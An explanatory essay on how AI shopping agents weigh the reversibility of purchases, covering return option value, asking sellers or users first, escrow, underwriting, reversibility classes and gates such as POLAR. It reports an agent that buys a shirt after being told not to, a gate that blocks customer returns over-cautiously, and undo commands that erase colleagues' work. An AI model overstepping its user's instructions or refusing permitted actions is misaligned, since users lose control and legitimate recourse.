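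If the shop charges $20 to hold the camera for the week, the list is still worth $74, but waiting beats buying now by only $54. The $74 is Arrow and Fisher's measure (*quasi-option value*), and the $54 is the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for business investments. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) showed that they aren't. An agent that confuses them might pay $60 to wait another week because the list is worth $74, even though waiting is worth only $54 more than buying now.

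The user can also lose the opportunity if the agent waits. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) points out that waiting makes sense only if the decision-maker expects to know more later or expects the action to become more beneficial. If neither is likely and the purchase looks good now, the agent should go ahead.

When returning a product is cheap, a buyer can learn by using it instead of waiting. Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2024), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, model a buyer who chooses between a familiar product and a new one, and can pay a fee to return the new one in exchange for the other. The buyer first learns from sources such as reviews, which take effort to read, and then learns more accurately by using the product. The option to return it makes the buyer do less research beforehand. A low fee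 also makes the buyer decide sooner, while a high fee makes the familiar product more attractive.

Buyers' behaviour suggests that the value of a return option varies widely between products. Anderson, Hansen and Simester (2009), in *The Option Value of Returns*, estimated it from the orders and returns of a mail-order clothing company's customers. The option was worth more than $15 per purchase of women's footwear, about 30% of the average price, but only about $3 for men's tops, perhaps because shoes are harder to judge from a catalogue. *How much do online consumers really value free product returns?* used eBay data and found that full refunds may be worth less to buyers than one might expect, and that a non-refundable delivery charge quickly reduces their value. That charge belongs in u in the formula for the expected loss.

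The rule that information never hurts applies to one person deciding alone. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) shows that this rule can fail when other people act on what they learn and cause a collapse that nobody can undo, as in a bank run. A struggling shop might be able to pay this month's refunds if customers request them at the usual rate. If shopping agents all publish that its refunds are late, everyone may request one at once, and most will get nothing.

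The value of an undo also falls as the window runs out. If 20 days pass and the user has found nothing wrong with the $800 camera, the chance that it is a mistake drops from 10% to about 1.5%, because the user would probably have noticed by then. If it is a mistake, the user has only a 63% chance of noticing in the last 10 days. Together, these lower the value of the right to return the camera from $72 on the day of purchase to about $7.

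## Decide whether to act, ask first or arrange the undo in advance

An agent can often get better terms before it buys, or find out more about what its user needs, although the comparison of the two camera shops treated each shop's terms as fixed. The agent can buy straight away, ask the seller for a promise, ask its user, pay for a better way to undo the purchase, or buy nothing.

### Buying now or not at all

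An agent should go ahead with a purchase if the gain is larger than the chance of a mistake times the loss from one. If a suitable camera is worth $900 to the user, buying from the $740 seller offers a gain of $160. With a 10% chance of a mistake and an expected loss of $533 from one, the purchase is still worth $107 on average. Buying nothing avoids the risk of needing an undo, but the user gives up that expected $107.

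If the chance of a mistake is above 30%, buying from the cheaper shop does more harm than good. The agent should then consider other shops before deciding not to buy. A mistake at the $800 shop costs only $76 on average, which is less than the $100 gain from buying there. Doing nothing can also be hard to undo, for example when someone else books the last seat on a flight.

### Asking the seller first

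A customer the $740 seller didn't know had a 30% chance of getting a refund on an opened camera. Suppose the agent asks before buying, and the manager promises in writing to take the camera back within 30 days, opened or not, for a $140 fee. The user now has a right to return it, so the undo can fail only if the user notices the problem too late or the shop doesn't pay. The chance of an undo rises from 29% to 89%, and the average total cost falls from $793 to $762, even with the fee.

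A refusal is useful too. If a manager who refuses beforehand would also refuse afterwards, the cheaper camera costs $814 on average, so the agent should pay $808 at the other shop. If half of all managers would make the promise, asking first lowers the average cost to about $785. The saving justifies an email, but probably not a trip across town.

The agent should check that the answer obliges the other party to undo the action, since "we usually take things back" only describes a habit. Asking can also backfire, because a manager who might have quietly made an exception for an unhappy customer may not want to promise one in writing. After a refusal, anyone who asks again has to change the manager's mind.

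### Asking the user

Asking the user first helps when the user knows something the agent doesn't, or when the possible loss is large enough that the user should decide whether to risk it. It doesn't make the shop any more willing to give a refund, but if the user can catch half of all mistakes by checking their lenses, the expected loss on the $740 camera falls from $53 to $27. That reduction is worth interrupting the user for a minute, but the reduction on a $6 pack of paper would be too small to justify asking.

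Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant approval prompts lead to fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend asking before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the user. A prompt that appears after a payment is too late to prevent it.

Experienced users seem to prefer interrupting an agent when needed to approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This works for code, which people can usually test and correct before they release it, but it works badly for a final sale, because interrupting an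 agent a second after it places an order doesn't cancel the order.

So an agent that otherwise works alone should still ask before a purchase like the $740 camera, and it should include the return terms in its question. If it only asks "Buy this camera for $740?", the user will likely say yes quickly. If it adds that this shop probably won't refund an opened camera and that another shop charges $60 more but will, the user can decide whether being able to return the camera is worth $60.

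The user's answer must also reach someone who can stop the purchase. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token for the user's account, and only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction. Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record of the user's limits and that the retailer check it before completing the sale.

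Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of what the user approved. But as Luitel points out, the protocol doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds that approval, so the record alone doesn't provide a way to undo the payment.

### Paying for a better undo route

The $800 shop in effect sells a 30-day return right for $60. Refundable fares work the same way. If a ticket costs $300 without a refund and $380 with one, the refundable ticket is cheaper on average when the chance of cancelling is above 21%, as long as the airline always pays the refund. An agent that books the cheapest fare by default is assuming that its user is less likely than that to cancel.

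A user may also get protection by choosing how to pay. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that the company is willing to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents. American Express executive Luke Gebb told Fortune that this was because agents would improve and confident customers would bring the company more transactions. He also said that there had probably been "as many press releases" about agent purchases as transactions, so in April 2026 there was little evidence of how the company would treat claims.

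*Escrow* gives the money to a third party, which releases it to the seller only when certain conditions are met. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose a version for agents that pay in stablecoins. A company called the operator passes the buyer's payment to an escrow contract, checks for evidence that the seller has delivered, and then pays the seller. The grade of undo changes along the way:

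| Stage | Who can return the money | Grade of undo |
|---|---|---|
| In escrow, before the hold expires | The operator | Needs the operator to act |
| In escrow, after the hold expires | The buyer, or anyone acting for them | Unilateral |
| With the seller, during the refund window | The operator, in an amount set by the seller's refund rules | By right or by request, depending on those rules |
| With the seller, after the refund window | Nobody, under the protocol | None |

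The expiry date on the hold protects the buyer if the seller never delivers and the operator does nothing. It has to fit the seller's deadlines. If the hold lasts longer than the seller's reservation, the buyer's money is stuck after the seat or camera has gone to someone else. If it is shorter, the seller may keep the item for a buyer who has already taken the money back. The draft sets separate deadlines for delivery, escrow and stock, with a safety margin between them, but has no results from a working system yet.

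Escrow would do little for a buyer whose camera arrives as described but doesn't fit their lenses. The seller has delivered, so the operator pays the seller, and the buyer still has to ask the seller for a refund. To cover this case, the buyer would have to make compatibility with their lenses a condition for releasing the money. Escrow also costs money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a system in which the escrow deducts fees for the platform and an evaluator before it pays the provider. Every job in that system goes through the same escrow contract, so a fault in it could affect all of an agent's orders at once.

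Some tasks require the user to hand over money before anyone can check the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding an underwriter, which charges a premium and compensates the user if the task fails. In the paper's example, a user gives an agent $10 to exchange for Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee goes into escrow, the underwriter charges the user $0.20, and the agent puts up $1 as collateral. If a failure lost the whole $10 and the collateral went towards the payout, the premium would cover the underwriter's average costs as long as fewer than about 2.2% of tasks failed. Buying cover makes sense for a user who puts the risk at 5%, but a user who puts it at 1% would be paying twice the expected loss.

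The user still depends on someone else's decision, because an evaluator has to rule that the failure is covered. But the user may face fewer interruptions. When an assistant agent acts for a person, Hua and colleagues require a second approval before the money moves, and either the person or the underwriter can give it. An underwriter has money at stake and will probably check more carefully than a tired user, but it has no reason to check for harms that its policy doesn't cover.

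A delay can also make an action reversible. Railway waits 48 hours before deleting data, so customers can undo a deletion on their own, but data they want gone stays around for two days. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) recommend putting irreversible steps last because users often change their minds while an agent is working. An agent planning a trip can compare hotels, check dates and draft messages before it pays for anything. If the user then chooses another city, the change wastes some work but no money.

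### Five classes of tool

Few published agent systems give these choices much support. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any rollback mechanism. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found a clear account of recovery in two and a clear way to challenge an agent's action in one. The systems may have unpublished controls.

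The classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose are one of the more careful attempts to fill this gap. Each comes with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent's principal can put back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed, without another person's intervention | Act, then notify |
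| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorization |

The $800 camera could be classed as R2, because the user can get a refund for the price of postage, or as R3, because the shop has to process the refund. The choice matters because only R2 allows a budget. A user could avoid the problem by setting the budget in expected losses. With a limit of $20 and a 10% chance of a mistake, the agent could buy the $800 camera without asking, since the expected loss is about $8, but it would have to ask about the $740 camera, where the expected loss is $53.

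Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can call. They put the 333 (62%) that only read information in R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put 31 (15%) in R1, 18 (9%) in R2, 39 (19%) in R3 and 115 (57%) in R4.

These labels are drafts. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and gave 148 ratings. Of these, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. The review is weak evidence about which labels are right, because Sufi is one of the paper's authors and relied on AI help. But it suggests that people need clearer rules for cases that involve someone else.

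Tools' built-in labels are no substitute for checking whether someone can compensate for an action. Many tools for agents use a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets a developer mark a tool as read-only, destructive or able to affect the outside world, but not as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own reversibility classes, 11 of the 13 compensable tools they could compare came out as irreversible and the other two as restorable.

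### POLAR and the weakest step

POLAR is a gate that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person label each tool in advance with one or more of five relations. The gate then uses the labels to look for a series of steps that would undo the action, and gives each step a score:

| Tier | What the label means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A tool exactly reverses the change | w |
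| T2 | The change is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | A tool compensates for the change at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an outside effect, such as an email | 0 |

Here w, a number up to 1, is the person's confidence in the label, and the loss is a fraction. The plan's score is the lowest score among its steps. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the gate blocks the action if the plan's score is below 0.80.

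When an undo needs several people to agree, the weakest-step score can overstate its chance of success. Suppose each person independently agrees 90% of the time. The score is 0.90 however many people are needed, but the chance that all of them agree is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for two people and 0.73 for three. The gate would allow the three-person plan even though its chance of success is below the threshold.

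Kang and colleagues don't present the score as a probability, and taking the minimum has advantages. One impossible step brings the whole plan's score to zero, and the gate can report which step caused the refusal. The minimum is also the correct probability if the people always answer alike. But that is the best case, so anyone who enters consent rates as weights will get a score that is either correct or too high.

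A single score also doesn't distinguish a fee from a risk. A ticket scores 0.85 if the airline will certainly refund it minus a 15% fee, or if the labeller is 85% sure of a full refund. On a $400 ticket, the fee means losing $60 for certain, while the uncertain refund could mean a 15% chance of losing $400. The average loss is the same, but a household that can't spare $400 should choose the fee.

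Kang and colleagues tried the gate with six AI models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average score for completing tasks rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the shop tasks.

The blocked actions suggest a reason. In the shop, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because their labels listed outside effects. With one model, it blocked returns 150 times. A return is the customer's way to undo a purchase, so blocking it as too hard to reverse leaves the purchase in place. AUP has a similar fault when it penalizes an agent for requesting a refund on the last day.

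It is also unclear how much the search for undo steps helped on the airline tasks. In separate runs with one model, a version that had no usable undo labels, and so refused nearly every change, gained 0.087 over an unguarded agent, while the full version gained 0.080. Neither figure measures how much harm the gate prevented.

### Payments and email as simply irreversible

Some systems make no estimate for actions that leave their control. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) coordinates several AI agents that work on the same files or servers. It requires each tool to prepare its own undo before it acts, so a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. No such preparation can take back an external email or a payment, so CoAgent marks both as unrecoverable and holds them until every agent ahead in an agreed order has finished.

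Whether a sent email counts as irreversible depends on the definition. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as irreversible, and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, but they call a settled payment irreversible. A correction can't make the customer forget the first email, but it may stop them from acting on a wrong price, which is often what matters.

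Treating every payment as irreversible has advantages. Designers need no data about refunds, they can't overestimate a seller's goodwill, and they have a reason to put payments last.

But the label, which is meant to make an agent careful, can make its choices worse because it treats generous and strict shops alike. If the agent believes that it can't return either camera, it expects a mistake to cost $740 at one shop and $800 at the other. It will then choose the cheaper shop however likely a mistake is, because it sees no reason to pay more for a better return policy. Yet at a 20% chance of a mistake, the $740 camera costs $32 more on average than the $800 one.

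A single label makes actions easier to count. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible and that a human was involved in some way in 73%. Its model Claude classified each call in isolation, and sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the 0.8% is a poor guide for shopping agents. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a long task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call.

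Anthropic's 0.8% is compatible with the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4, because Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once and Anthropic counted every use. Agents read files far more often than they email customers. Neither figure measures how many actions need someone else's agreement to undo.

### Restorations that erase someone else's work

An agent may be able to restore an earlier state alone and still need to ask before doing so. When Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved file erased a second writer's work, they also tested two more careful methods. One restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. The other compares the versions and tries to remove just the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four test files:

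| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Remove only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

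Their other tests had similar results. In one, an agent saved a change in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, and a colleague then saved another. A command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed the colleague's from the current history and left the agent's there. In a database test, an agent undid its work by deleting a table it had created, which also deleted a row that someone had since added.

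After that deletion, the database matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that match would have passed. Developers who test an undo should also check that other people's later work has survived.

Other systems handle later changes differently. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that lets people supervise an agent across several applications. If a colleague edits a shared document while the agent is working, TaskVM asks the user to resolve the conflict instead of overwriting the edit. CoAgent can reverse other agents' later changes, put the misplaced change where it belongs, and then reapply the rest. This works when every change has a prepared undo and the other agents follow the same rules, so it doesn't cover a colleague who has already printed the document.

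If the agent leaves the file alone, it can no longer undo its edit by itself and must ask the colleague to help separate the two edits. This makes a quick recovery less likely, but leaving the file alone is still the better default unless the agent's mistake is doing more damage than losing the colleague's work would.

### How these decisions go wrong

Errors in these decisions can make an action look either safer or riskier than it is:

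| Error | The risk looks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that the user's approval makes the seller more willing | Too low | The agent buys things that the user can't return |
| Asking for approval so often that users stop reading | Too low | Users approve mistakes they could have caught |
| Scoring an undo by its weakest step | Too low | The agent relies on undos that need too many people to agree |
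| Counting refunds obtained by pressure | Too low | The agent prefers sellers who give in to threats |
| Expecting escrow to cover a change of mind | Too low | The seller gets paid for a camera that doesn't fit |
| Ignoring what others have done since | Too low | The undo erases their work |
| Calling every payment irreversible | Too high | The agent asks too often, or ignores return policies when it compares sellers |
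| Taking a first "we can't" as final | Too high | The user gives up on something recoverable |
| Blocking returns because they are hard to reverse | Too high | The original mistake stays in place |

When an agent overstates risks, its operator finds out within days because users complain about needless questions and refusals. Understated risks may go unnoticed for months, until a purchase fails and the seller refuses to help. An operator who adjusts the agent mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too willing to act. Counting failed undos separately would help correct this.
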